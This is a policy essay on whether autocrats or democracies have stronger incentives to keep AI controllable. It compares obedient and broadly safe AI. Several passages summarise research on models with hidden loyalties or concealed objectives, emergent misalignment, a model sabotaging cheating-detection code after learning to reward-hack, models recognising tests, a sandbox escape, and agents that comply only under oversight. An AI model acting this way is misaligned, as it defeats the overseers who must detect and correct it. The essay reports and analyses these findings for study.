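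Divided power can protect safety laws as well. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Donald Trump later signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but he could not repeal them himself. California had already required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

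Illinois has gone further with its law on auditing AI developers. Audits could help courts and insurers judge how careful a developer has been, but only if the auditors understand the systems and don't depend on the developer for their next contract. A state law also can't stop a developer in another country.

The US government has preferred voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. These measures are sensible, but a company that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty. The accord lets the president claim to have acted on safety without slowing the companies down, which appeals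 to a leader who fears both an accident and a Chinese lead.

In a 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. But the survey didn't show how many of them would vote against a candidate they otherwise liked because of AI, and a president may safely ignore an opinion that changes few votes.

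The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any group of elected governments. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and an accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of them. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its withdrawal from the European market and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

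The Commission has had these powers only briefly, so they are better evidence of what European governments were willing to legislate than of what they will enforce. The EU has also become less demanding elsewhere. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that the EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and education, until December 2027 and August 2028.

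Europe's greater caution may have little to do with voters. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so Europe loses fewer jobs and less tax revenue from strict rules than the United States would. In the rule for comparing incentives, *c* is therefore lower for European governments. The officials who enforce the rules also don't stand for election, which makes it easier for them to spend years on a danger that has not yet affected how people vote.

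### Money against votes

Companies that expect to lose from regulation have a strong reason to organise against it, while each voter would gain only slightly from lobbying for it. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. It set out to help candidates who oppose strict AI rules win in the 2026 midterm elections. Such spending can frighten even politicians it never targets, because a candidate can lose more from a hostile advertising campaign than she gains from supporting a safety bill that few voters have heard of.

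The industry was divided. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Those rules would apply to Anthropic too, though it might also benefit if they made its less careful competitors spend more on safety. Opponents of strict rules still had several times as much money.

The deeper problem, Khlaaf and Myers West argue, is that AI companies and safety organisations in the United States have taken over decisions about which risks to accept, and have used the supposed race with China and speculation about existential risk to justify weaker standards for military AI. Starr thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure risks and leave those decisions to the public's representatives. Khlaaf and Myers West are too quick to treat concern about existential risk as an excuse for lower standards, since many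 people who share that concern want development to slow down. But their criticism of the companies' influence fits the White House Accord well, because the companies that signed it will largely be policing themselves.

Selectorate theory predicts that elected leaders will need the public more than they need any one company. Campaign money weakens that prediction, because a leader who needs millions of votes may need a few rich donors to win them. Donors have the most influence when voters pay little attention. After an accident that killed hundreds of people, few candidates would want to defend the company responsible, however much it had spent on their campaigns.

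Electoral pressure is therefore most useful against AI failures that hurt many voters and leave them able to tell who was responsible. For these failures, an elected government probably has a stronger incentive than a dictator to demand that AI be kept controllable. Elections do much less to prevent a catastrophe that has no precedent, and voters cannot punish anyone for one that ends elections. A president who took that danger seriously would have to act mainly on her own judgement, as a dictator would, but would also have to persuade a legislature.

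## What rulers believe about the risk

A ruler who acts on his own judgement will pay to prevent only the dangers he believes in. Suppose the real chance of losing control of an AI system is 5%, and the control programme from the earlier example would reduce it to 3%. The ruler's officials tell him that the chance is 2% and that the programme would reduce it to 1.2%. He therefore expects a cut of 0.8 percentage points instead of 2, so he values the programme at 8 instead of 20. He refuses to pay 10 for it, even though he would bear the whole loss and expects to be in power when it comes.

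A ruler with three times as much to lose would still fund the programme unless he believed it would reduce the risk by less than a sixth of the actual amount. So critics who call dictators misinformed need to show that dictators are badly misinformed, and more so than presidents and chief executives.

A dictator might underestimate the danger because his subordinates hide bad news, he has picked advisers who will not contradict him, or power has made him overconfident. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, honest reports will not help a ruler who trusts his own judgment too much to believe them.

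### Bad news that never arrives

The economist Ronald Wintrobe described what he called the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). People who fear a ruler will not criticise him, so he cannot tell real support from pretence. As his power over them grows, they have more reason to pretend, and he knows less about how secure he is.

Officials have the same reasons to pretend, since their careers depend on the news they deliver. The Soviet Union executed the civil servants who ran its 1937 census because the results were unsatisfactory, which probably made their successors less frank.

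Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, used satellite records of light at night to estimate how much autocracies exaggerate their economic growth. Light increases with economic activity, and officials can't easily fake it. He compared these records with official economic figures for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, using Freedom House's ratings of political freedom to tell autocracies from democracies. For the same growth in light, autocracies reported more economic growth. He estimates that they overstate their yearly growth by about 35%, so a true rate of 2% would be reported as 2.7%. Differences in economic structure and level of development did not explain the gap.

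This is good evidence that autocracies publish false figures, but their rulers may not believe those figures. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), found more exaggeration in years of low growth and before elections, which suggests that governments aim some of the exaggeration at the public. Rulers can also look for better information. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable, Li Keqiang, later China's premier, said in 2007 that his province's GDP figures were "for reference only" and that he relied on measures such as electricity use.

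If news about AI reached a ruler with the same distortion as these growth figures, he would perceive about 74% of the danger (2 divided by 2.7). The control programme would be worth about 15 to him, and he would still choose it. But if an engineer, an institute director and a minister each played down the danger by that much, he would perceive only about 41% of it, and the programme's value would fall to about 8. Martinez measured only the final published figure, so these numbers illustrate how small distortions compound and are not estimates.

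AI risk is also harder to check than economic growth. Li could compare his officials' figures with electricity use, but a fault in an AI system may leave no trace until it causes a failure. An official who conceals a 5% chance of disaster will therefore usually go undetected.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, observe that local officials may underreport incidents when leaders demand stability, but exaggerate threats when leaders demand vigilance. A ruler who made loss of control a priority might therefore hear about dangers that did not exist. He might also hear that his control programme had removed the risk entirely, and see no reason to fund further work.

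### Choosing advisers for loyalty

Even accurate reports are of little use to a ruler whose advisers don't understand them. *Dictators and Their Viziers* (Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2011) models why a ruler might choose such advisers on purpose. In the model, the ruler appoints a vizier, or chief adviser, who may have a chance to join a plot against him. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the plotters are strong enough to win, so he can betray the ruler when the plot is likely to succeed. A mediocre one can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he stays loyal if most plots fail.

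Suppose that three plots in ten would succeed with the vizier's help, and that he would lose as much by joining a failed plot as he would gain by joining a successful one. A mediocre vizier never joins, because he would expect to lose. A competent vizier can tell which three will succeed and joins only those. But suppose the competent vizier's advice would also reduce the ruler's yearly chance of falling through a blunder by five percentage points.

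Appointing the competent vizier would increase a ruler's yearly risk of a successful coup by 1.5 percentage points if he faces a plot once every 20 years, and by 15 points if he faces one every other year. The more secure ruler should therefore appoint him, while the other should choose the mediocre one. Egorov and Sonin likewise concluded that weak and vulnerable dictators have the most reason to sacrifice competence. Sonin later called the work a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how such regimes work but is often no good for precise estimates.

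The model applies less well to AI specialists than to ministers. Knowing how neural networks fail doesn't help an engineer predict whether a coup will succeed, so a ruler who fears a coup could employ excellent engineers and still fill his cabinet with loyal but mediocre ministers. But the engineers' warnings would have to reach him through that cabinet. He might also fear the engineers for a different reason, since people who can direct a powerful AI system could direct it against him.

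A later model, in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, is more damaging to the claim that autocrats have the stronger incentive. A ruler who represses his opponents is safer for now but will suffer more if he ever falls. With more at stake, he puts more weight on loyalty and less on competence in choosing advisers, and becomes more likely to choose the wrong policy. Having more to lose therefore makes his beliefs less accurate. Suppose repression doubles what a ruler would lose from 1,000 to 2,000, but his new advisers lead him to believe in only 40% of the danger, down from 90%. The value he places on the control programme then falls from 18 to 16.

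The paper argues that this can happen even in highly institutionalised autocracies, which would include China. Its examples, such as Hitler's attack on the Soviet Union and Mao's Great Leap Forward, are less convincing because they are disasters picked with hindsight. They don't show how often dictators avoid such mistakes or how often elected leaders make them.

### Overconfidence

Nathanael Fast and three colleagues ran five experiments on whether feeling powerful makes people overconfident, reported in *Power and Overconfident Decision Making* (2012). In the first three, they made some participants feel powerful by asking them to recall a time when they had power. The fourth measured how much power people had at work, and the fifth assigned participants to high-power or low-power roles. Those who felt powerful made overconfident decisions and lost money as a result, for example by betting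 too much on the accuracy of their own knowledge.

In the third experiment, a sense of power rather than a good mood explained this overconfidence. The effect disappeared in the fourth when participants were not thinking about their power. It also disappeared in the fifth when the researchers made powerful participants feel incompetent in the area where they held power.

An earlier experiment by Fast and others bears more directly on control (Stanford GSB, 2008). Participants had to predict the roll of a die, and could either roll it themselves or let someone else do it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll it, compared with 58% of the low-power group, though who rolls doesn't affect the odds. Rolling it themselves had no downside, so the choice may have been harmless. But a ruler with the same illusion of control might accept a dangerous AI system because his own people were running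 it.

Remembering a moment of power in a laboratory is different from ruling a country for 20 years. The effect might be larger in a dictator, because nobody dares to remind him of his mistakes and because cautious people seldom seize power. It might also be smaller, because the participants were safe, whereas a dictator who worries about his generals may not feel powerful. He may also feel incompetent about AI, which could protect him from overconfidence unless his advisers reassured him.

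These experiments compared people with more and less power, not political systems. They suggest that a popular president, or a founder who controls his company's board, could become overconfident too. They matter for comparing regimes mainly if dictators feel more powerful than other leaders or have fewer people to correct them.

### What a regime's AI can learn

Farrell (2023) argues in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* that machine learning can't repair data that people have falsified for political reasons, in response to Harari's argument that AI could make centralised government work better. If so, even though a machine has no career to protect, using AI might not solve the problem of frightened subordinates.

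In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, Yang describes an authoritarian data problem. Under repression, people avoid saying what they think, and the regime trains its AI on what they do say. That data contains few examples of open dissent, so the AI learns little about how to recognise it. When people start to speak freely in a crisis, they use language that was rare in the training data.

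Yang tested this with ten million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site, and a Chinese company's model for scoring how politically sensitive a post is. AI censored less accurately where there had been more repression, especially during crises. Training it on more censored posts barely helped, but, as Farrell explains, adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, improved it a good deal.

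Law (2026), in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, doubts that foreign data can fully solve the problem, because people in China use puns and coded phrases that are much less common on Western platforms. Chinese censorship still needs human reviewers for ambiguous cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist who sees hope in these weaknesses, but his point about language fits Yang's results, since outside data could improve the system without making it reliable.

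Yang studied censorship, and a ruler who misjudges his citizens could still be well informed about his AI systems. He would learn whether they are controllable from engineers' tests and accident reports. The same problem would arise if engineers learned to leave failures out of these records. An AI system meant to spot dangerous behaviour would then have few examples to learn from. It might also work well for years in calm conditions, giving the ruler good reason to trust it, and then fail in a crisis.

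Anastasopoulos and Lian describe another difficulty they call the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that looks for threats needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold flags many innocent people, who may then turn against the regime, while a high one lets real opponents escape notice.

The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose a 99% accurate system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It will probably catch all or nearly all of the ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. The police can't investigate every alarm properly, and a real threat may go unnoticed among the false ones.

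Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far when they say that better AI can't remove this problem. If the system were 99.99% accurate, it would flag only about 100 innocent people, which a large police force could handle. They argue more convincingly that people change their behaviour to avoid detection, which makes the system's training data out of date, and that officials manipulate the system for their own ends. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Anyone who read those codes as health data would have been misled about both the epidemic and the protest.

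The same arithmetic applies to monitoring AI systems. If a developer checks a million actions by its AI agents and ten are dangerous, a monitor that is 99% accurate will produce about 10,000 false alarms, whether the developer is in Beijing or California. But a developer can tolerate more false alarms than a police force can, because people wrongly targeted by the police might join a protest, and AI agents stopped by mistake won't. The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for a ruler trying to understand his people, but less so when he is supervising AI systems.

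It is also unclear how badly these systems fail in practice. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report that recorded incidents of dissent in China have continued to rise despite its advanced surveillance. They acknowledge that dissent might have been even greater without that surveillance.

### Machines that agree with the ruler

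Farrell and colleagues worry more that rulers will believe AI's output than that AI will miss dissent. They argue that machine learning may create a false appearance of consensus that hides divisions in society until it is too late. For example, newspapers and officials might repeat the leader's opinions, and the output of an AI system trained on their words might then indicate that his policies are working. He would continue with those policies, and newspapers and officials would praise them again. Farrell later wrote that the arguments in their essay were better described as "plausibility claims".

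More recent evidence supports one step of this argument. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media' finds that AI models can't hallucinate*, describes a study in Nature in which researchers further trained Meta's AI model Llama 2 on 6,400 examples of news scripted by the Chinese state. The retrained model gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original nearly 80% of the time. After 64,000 examples, it described China as democratic when asked whether the country was an autocracy.

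American models show traces of the same influence. The researchers asked several of them identical political questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. A Chinese official who consulted a foreign model in Chinese might therefore still read some of his government's propaganda. The researchers did not test whether officials believe such answers, or whether state media also make a model less honest about technical risks.

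AI systems also flatter people who have no power. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants in the experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering models more. A researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* says chatbots often put a user's delusional thoughts in a positive light and dismiss evidence against them.

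Flattery of this kind could mislead an elected leader or a chief executive as easily as a dictator, but fewer people would be in a position to correct a dictator's system. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model too flattering, after many users complained in public. A system built for one ruler would not have many users to complain. Its engineers would have to decide whether to let it contradict him, and they would have the same fears as his human advisers. If the system told him that he already had AI under control, he might dismiss the people who could show him that he didn't.

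### What suspicion can catch

Dictators know that people lie to them, and many work hard to find out the truth. They run secret opinion polls, accept petitions and pay rival agencies to watch one another. China's state news agency also writes confidential reports for leaders on subjects it does not cover publicly. A ruler who trusts nobody might be just as suspicious of AI, and demand proof that he can switch it off.

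Rival agencies can be useful if they don't share the same weaknesses. If two agencies each independently have a 50% chance of finding and reporting a fault, the ruler has a 75% chance of hearing about it. But if both rely on the same tests or fear the same punishment, the second agency adds little.

This kind of suspicion should work well against a disloyal engineer. If he hid a command that would let a general take over a military AI system, a rival agency would gain by exposing him, and the ruler would quickly understand the accusation because he fears plots most.

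An unintended failure in an AI system is much harder for an autocrat to detect than a plot. There are no secret meetings or payments to discover, so watching the engineers reveals nothing. Rival agencies may not know what to look for either, especially if they use the same model themselves.

Suspicion can even make such failures harder to discover. Soviet prosecutors in the late 1920s and 1930s blamed industrial accidents on "wreckers", engineers who had supposedly sabotaged their own factories. An engineer who expects to be accused of sabotage has a strong reason to hide an accidental fault.

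Suspicion does not guarantee a correct judgement either. In 1941 Stalin's own spies repeatedly warned him that Germany was about to attack. He was more worried about being deceived than about being invaded, so he suspected a trick to draw him into war and left his army unprepared.

A ruler who buys AI to deal with disloyal agents is unlikely to suspect that the AI itself may misbehave, but would do better to consider that risk as well as the loyalty of the people who built it. Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* lists help with disloyal agents among AI's main advantages for autocrats. A dictator would easily understand how AI can be tested for misbehaviour, because secret police sometimes test an official's loyalty by offering him a chance to betray the regime. AI researchers similarly give a model an opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does, although some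 models can recognise such tests.

### Whether companies and elected governments know more

No equivalent of the night-light study exists for AI risk, so any comparison of how well these leaders understand it must rely on indirect evidence. Elected governments have some clear advantages. Martinez told VOA (2022) that journalists, opposition politicians and people who file freedom of information requests all check a democracy's figures. Farrell and colleagues add that elected governments learn from votes and public debate whether their policies are working, though they think AI may weaken this feedback by spreading disinformation.

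These checks failed before the 2003 invasion of Iraq because of secrecy. The American and British governments justified the invasion by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which it did not, and the public could not examine the intelligence. Later inquiries, which most dictatorships would not have allowed, exposed the mistake, but an inquiry would come too late for an AI system that nobody could stop. Governments also depend on developers for much of what they know about new models. Britain has reduced this dependence by testing models at its AI Security Institute, which found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could escape a sandbox.

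AI companies know the most about their own systems, because they see the test results first. Their employees also risk far less by criticising them than officials risk by criticising a dictator. But companies can still discourage people from sharing bad news. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the journalist Kelsey Piper reported it in Vox. This pressure was milder than what officials face under a dictator, and a free press helped to end it.

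A dictator probably knows less than an elected leader or a chief executive about failures that his subordinates could hide. His disadvantage is likely to be smaller for dangers common to all advanced AI systems, because foreign companies, institutes and newspapers publish a great deal about them. Yang found that uncensored posts from abroad improved Chinese censorship, and foreign research could likewise improve a Chinese leader's understanding of AI risk. But he would hear more about American failures than about those in his own laboratories, and might conclude that the danger lies mainly in American AI.

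## Obedient AI and safe AI are different demands

Critics of dictators suspect that even a ruler who understood the danger of losing control of AI would spend his money on making it obey him, and that this would do little for anyone else's safety.

Personally obedient AI does what one particular person orders, even if the order is illegal or harms others. Broadly safe AI stays under legitimate human correction and avoids serious harm to anyone, including its operator's opponents. Both must follow instructions as the speaker meant them. For example, a ruler who tells a system to end bread queues doesn't want it to close the bakeries. Both must also let their principal (the person on whose behalf they act) correct them or switch them off, and they must hide nothing from the principal, who can't correct a fault unless he can see it.

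An AI system that is personally obedient to a ruler carries out his harmful orders. A broadly safe one refuses them, but does not resist if its operators then retrain it or turn it off. The ruler alone decides who may inspect an obedient system, whereas a safe one needs some inspectors he cannot dismiss, because he may be the person giving the harmful orders. When he dies or someone lawfully replaces him, the obedient system has lost the only person it answers to, while the safe one accepts correction from his successor.

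The word "legitimate" in the definition of broad safety is hard to interpret. A useful test is whether the people correcting the system hold their positions under their country's own rules. The ban on serious harm can then rule out the worst orders. Assuming that no dictator has legitimate authority is less useful, because AI under a dictator's control could then never be broadly safe, and the question would be settled by definition.

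### A crowd, a stolen password and a closed system

If a ruler ordered armed drones to fire on a peaceful crowd, drones built to obey the ruler personally would fire, while broadly safe ones would refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) similarly compares a model that refuses to help someone seize power illegitimately to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It applies the same standard even to requests from Anthropic.

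The ruler has not lost control of the drones if he can still readily ground them, though he might call their refusal a loss of control. He has lost the use of a weapon, but the weapon is not acting on its own. However, a system that can refuse may do so wrongly, for example by mistaking an armed attack for a protest.

Suppose a general steals the password that an AI system uses to recognise the ruler. The system will obey the general immediately. To take over a human army, he would have to win over other officers, many of whom would wait to see who was winning. The ruler could make theft harder by having the system check his face and voice as well. But if he died suddenly, nobody could redirect the system, and it might keep carrying out his last orders. That would be a loss of control even though the system had never disobeyed anyone. He could avoid this by giving an heir access, but the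 heir could then use it to take power early.

A broadly safe system would treat the password only as evidence of authority. If someone new suddenly began giving orders that broke the rules, it would stop and wait for confirmation from other people, such as a court or a ruling council. It would sometimes also stop when the new person was a lawful successor, which could be disastrous in a war. Even constitutional lawyers might disagree about whom it should obey in a disputed succession, so stopping is probably safer than choosing a side.

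A system is hardest to classify when it obeys its ruler, has never harmed anyone, and can be examined only by his own staff. A safe system would have the same record. Outsiders can't find out what it would do if he ordered it to round up the opposition, and he can't be sure that his staff have told him about its faults. Even if it has no faults, it is not broadly safe, because nobody outside his circle can correct it. Broad safety doesn't require governments to publish the details of their military AI, which would help their enemies. Elected governments also keep weapons secret, but they usually let some legislators or inspectors examine them.

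### Why rulers want obedience

Dictators want obedient machines because their human enforcers are unreliable. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that AI gives autocrats unprecedented surveillance powers but that "seeing is not enforcing". People still have to make the arrests, and they can shirk, defect or disobey. They can also ask for money, promotion or a share of power in return for their loyalty.

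Russia shows how well surveillance and enforcement can work together against isolated people. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that a court sentenced a 15-year-old girl to 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing "Navalny", the late opposition leader's surname, on a bus stop in a district that anti-extremism police were monitoring. A pensioner identified from surveillance footage got three years of restricted freedom for writing "No to War" on buildings. Police officers risk little by arresting a teenager or a pensioner. They risk much more by confronting 100,000 people who might be in power next week, which is when a ruler most needs them to obey.

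Global Voices reports that China, Russia, Iran, Belarus and Venezuela, among others, sell and exchange AI infrastructure used for repression, and that authoritarian regimes also buy Western technology for this purpose. Feldstein (2026) writes in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that AI offers authoritarian leaders scale, speed and efficiency, but also helps activists organise and expose corruption.

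A ruler could use AI to watch his subordinates or to replace them, as the political scientist Seva Gunitsky explains in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), a summary of an article he wrote with Bruce Schneier. A Chinese system called Zero Trust monitored officials by comparing more than 150 government databases, and flagged 8,700 people for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, so a ruler cannot always install the surveillance he wants.

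Autocracies have made less progress in replacing people with AI. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters don't exist and that the police will never search their homes. Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. These are only announcements, and elected governments also hope to save money by automating office work. Rulers' distrust is clearer in the armed forces. The War on the Rocks article *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* presents Xi's purges of generals and his turn to military AI as two signs that he doesn't trust his commanders.

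If rulers replaced their human enforcers with AI, they would remove an unplanned safeguard, which is that people can refuse orders. Suppose an order to fire needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing. The chance that all ten obey is only 11%. Ten drone squadrons running the same AI model would probably all respond alike, so if the model had a 20% chance of refusing, all ten would obey 80% of the time. Real commanders don't decide independently, because they watch one another, but this makes them even more dangerous to a ruler, since one refusal can set off many.

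Gunitsky doubts that AI would free rulers from their dependence on other people. They would still need engineers whose work they can't judge, and he compares these engineers to the Praetorian Guard, the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who eventually sold the empire to the highest bidder. An engineer who wanted to help a rebel would only have to delay a few warnings. Most autocracies would also have to rent advanced AI from abroad, so a foreign government might be able to cut off their access. Two American companies, OpenAI and Oracle, will run the Emirates' main data centre. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everybody until the department lifted the order on 30 June.

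### Coups that need fewer people

The same technology could help someone become a dictator. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could do much of the work of those helpers. The would-be dictator might be a head of state, a general or the head of an AI company. Davidson discusses the argument at length in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

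The paper discusses AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, and small groups that have sole access to the most powerful systems. It also describes hidden loyalties, in which a system appears to serve an institution but secretly works for one person. If AI systems helped build their successors, a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. All this depends on AI that could replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, which does not yet exist.

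A sitting dictator wants AI that is loyal to him, and AI secretly loyal to someone else would be a grave threat. This gives him a strong reason to fund tests for hidden loyalties, which might also reveal dangerous aims that nobody intended. Anthropic researchers ran a similar test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could question the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. Four teams and one model are not much evidence, but the result suggests that inspectors need this deeper access. A ruler would hesitate to grant it, because people who can find a hidden loyalty may also know how to create one.

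Davidson and his co-authors recommend rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and shared access to powerful capabilities. A president who respects the constitution loses little by accepting these measures. A dictator would welcome audits of his generals' AI systems, but shared access would give his rivals some of his power.

### AI that obeys the law first

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative to personal obedience. In the paper's terms, an AI agent is loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to his instructions. A law-following AI is loyal only within the law, and refuses illegal orders. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever this would serve its principal. It may still obey many laws because being caught would hurt him, just as a drug smuggler might drive carefully to avoid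 the police. So an agent that behaves well under supervision could still be a henchman.

O'Keefe and colleagues think there may be a market for AI henchmen, and that they would be most dangerous in government. Legal immunities often protect officials and the state from lawsuits, so a henchman working for the state has less reason to avoid breaking the law. They therefore suggest that governments should have to show that an AI agent follows the law before they use it. The law would impose duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. Agents would not need to obey every regulation perfectly, since constitutional law, criminal law and the basic law on injuries matter most. A shorter article, *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025), stresses that tests of whether an agent follows the law must include cases in which someone instructs it to break the law.

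Such tests may not be reliable. Hernandez Delgado (2025) warns in *The Law-Following AI Framework* that an agent might appear to comply during an evaluation and stop complying once oversight weakens. Law-following AI is also still an early idea, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, call it only a "plausibly desirable" form of AI.

The proposal to make AI follow the law is much weaker in a dictatorship, where the ruler can change the law. China's constitution limited presidents to two terms until 2018, when the legislature removed the limit by 2,958 votes to two. A law-following AI would have accepted the change because it was lawful. It would also have to help police fire on a crowd if a valid decree allowed them to. This doesn't refute O'Keefe and colleagues, who rest part of their case on the legitimacy of democratically enacted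 laws, but it means that following the law doesn't make an AI system broadly safe.

Some autocrats might still want an AI that follows the law, because it would refuse to help a general overthrow the government. A party's leaders could also use it to stop one member from taking all the power. It is least suited to a ruler who holds power by breaking his own country's rules.

### Whether money spent on obedience also buys safety

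Much of the work that makes AI obedient also makes it safe, and if all of it did, a dictator's motives would hardly matter. Engineers building a loyal system must be able to detect when it is lying, turn it off, and get it to follow instructions as intended. A ruler who funded this research could also make AI safer in other countries if he let his scientists publish it. He might let them, since knowing how to detect deception in a model doesn't help a foreign rival overthrow him.

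But he would also pay for secrecy, which could cancel out much of the benefit. In the earlier example, a control programme that cut the chance of a loss of control from 5% to 3% was worth 20 to a ruler who would lose 1,000. Suppose that this programme relies on outside inspectors, and that for the same price he could have a version that is loyal to him and closed to outsiders. With fewer people to find its faults, the closed version would cut the chance only to 4.5%, which is worth 5 to him. But it would also cut his risk of falling to a coup by two percentage points, which is worth 20 if a coup would be as bad for him as a loss of control. He would choose the closed version because it is worth 25 to him, although everyone else would get only a quarter of the protection.

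If he had twice as much to lose, the open version would be worth 40 to him and the closed one 50, so he would prefer the closed version even more strongly. Someone who looked only at each ruler's spending on AI control would not see the difference. These numbers are invented. He would choose the open version if outside inspection mattered more than the example assumes, or if coups were less likely.

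Training a system to obey harmful orders might also make it behave worse in general. In a related experiment, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The retrained model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, such as what it wished for humanity, while the original model gave none.

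Two comparisons in the same study suggest that betrayal of the user spread to other behaviour much more than obedience did, which makes the result less alarming for a ruler who wants obedience. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared. A version of GPT-4o that had learned to comply with harmful requests rarely gave hostile answers to the unrelated questions, although it complied with many more harmful requests.

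*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), a later Anthropic paper by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, points the same way. In 12% of trials, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage code meant to detect such cheating. When the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that a ruler could perhaps train a system to carry out cruel orders without making it treacherous towards him, which would help him keep control at his victims' expense. However, neither experiment involved a system that spends years deceiving other people on its master's behalf. Such deception is closer to writing insecure code for an unsuspecting user than to openly granting a request.

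*Without Fundamental Advances, Rebellion and Coup d'État are the Inevitable Outcomes*, an unfinished outline modelled on an essay about AI alignment, argues that fear and suppression are crude ways to secure loyalty because they leave many aspects of it unspecified. An official who fears execution knows not to join a plot, but his fear doesn't help him decide whether to report a fault or correct a mistaken order, or how to act sensibly in an unforeseen situation. Likewise, a model punished for every act of disobedience might learn to obey only when someone is checking.

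The outline then wrongly concludes that we should find few or no dictatorships in large countries at any time in history, and the piece reads like a parody of the essay it copies. Dictators have ruled large countries for decades with frightened and imperfectly loyal officials, partly because they could watch those officials, play them off against one another and replace them one at a time. A ruler would find that harder with a single AI model doing all the officials' jobs.

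### Democracies and companies want obedience too

Elected leaders also have to deal with officials who stall. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, describes officials who delay orders, leak or refuse to cooperate as quiet guardians of democracy, and expects aspiring autocrats to use AI to find them unless democracies create new legal protections. But some officials obstruct lawful policies that voters chose. An elected government can fairly expect officials to carry out its lawful orders, but not to help it break the law.

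Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The systems included American number-plate readers, British facial recognition vans and a Chinese policing platform. They found features that make authoritarian practices possible in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary significantly between regimes. Examples include police use of centralised administrative data, and human oversight that fails because users don't follow the rules. A British court can still stop a police force in a way that a Chinese one can't, and six selected cases can't show how common these features are. But the cases do show that democracies buy systems that a less scrupulous government could misuse.

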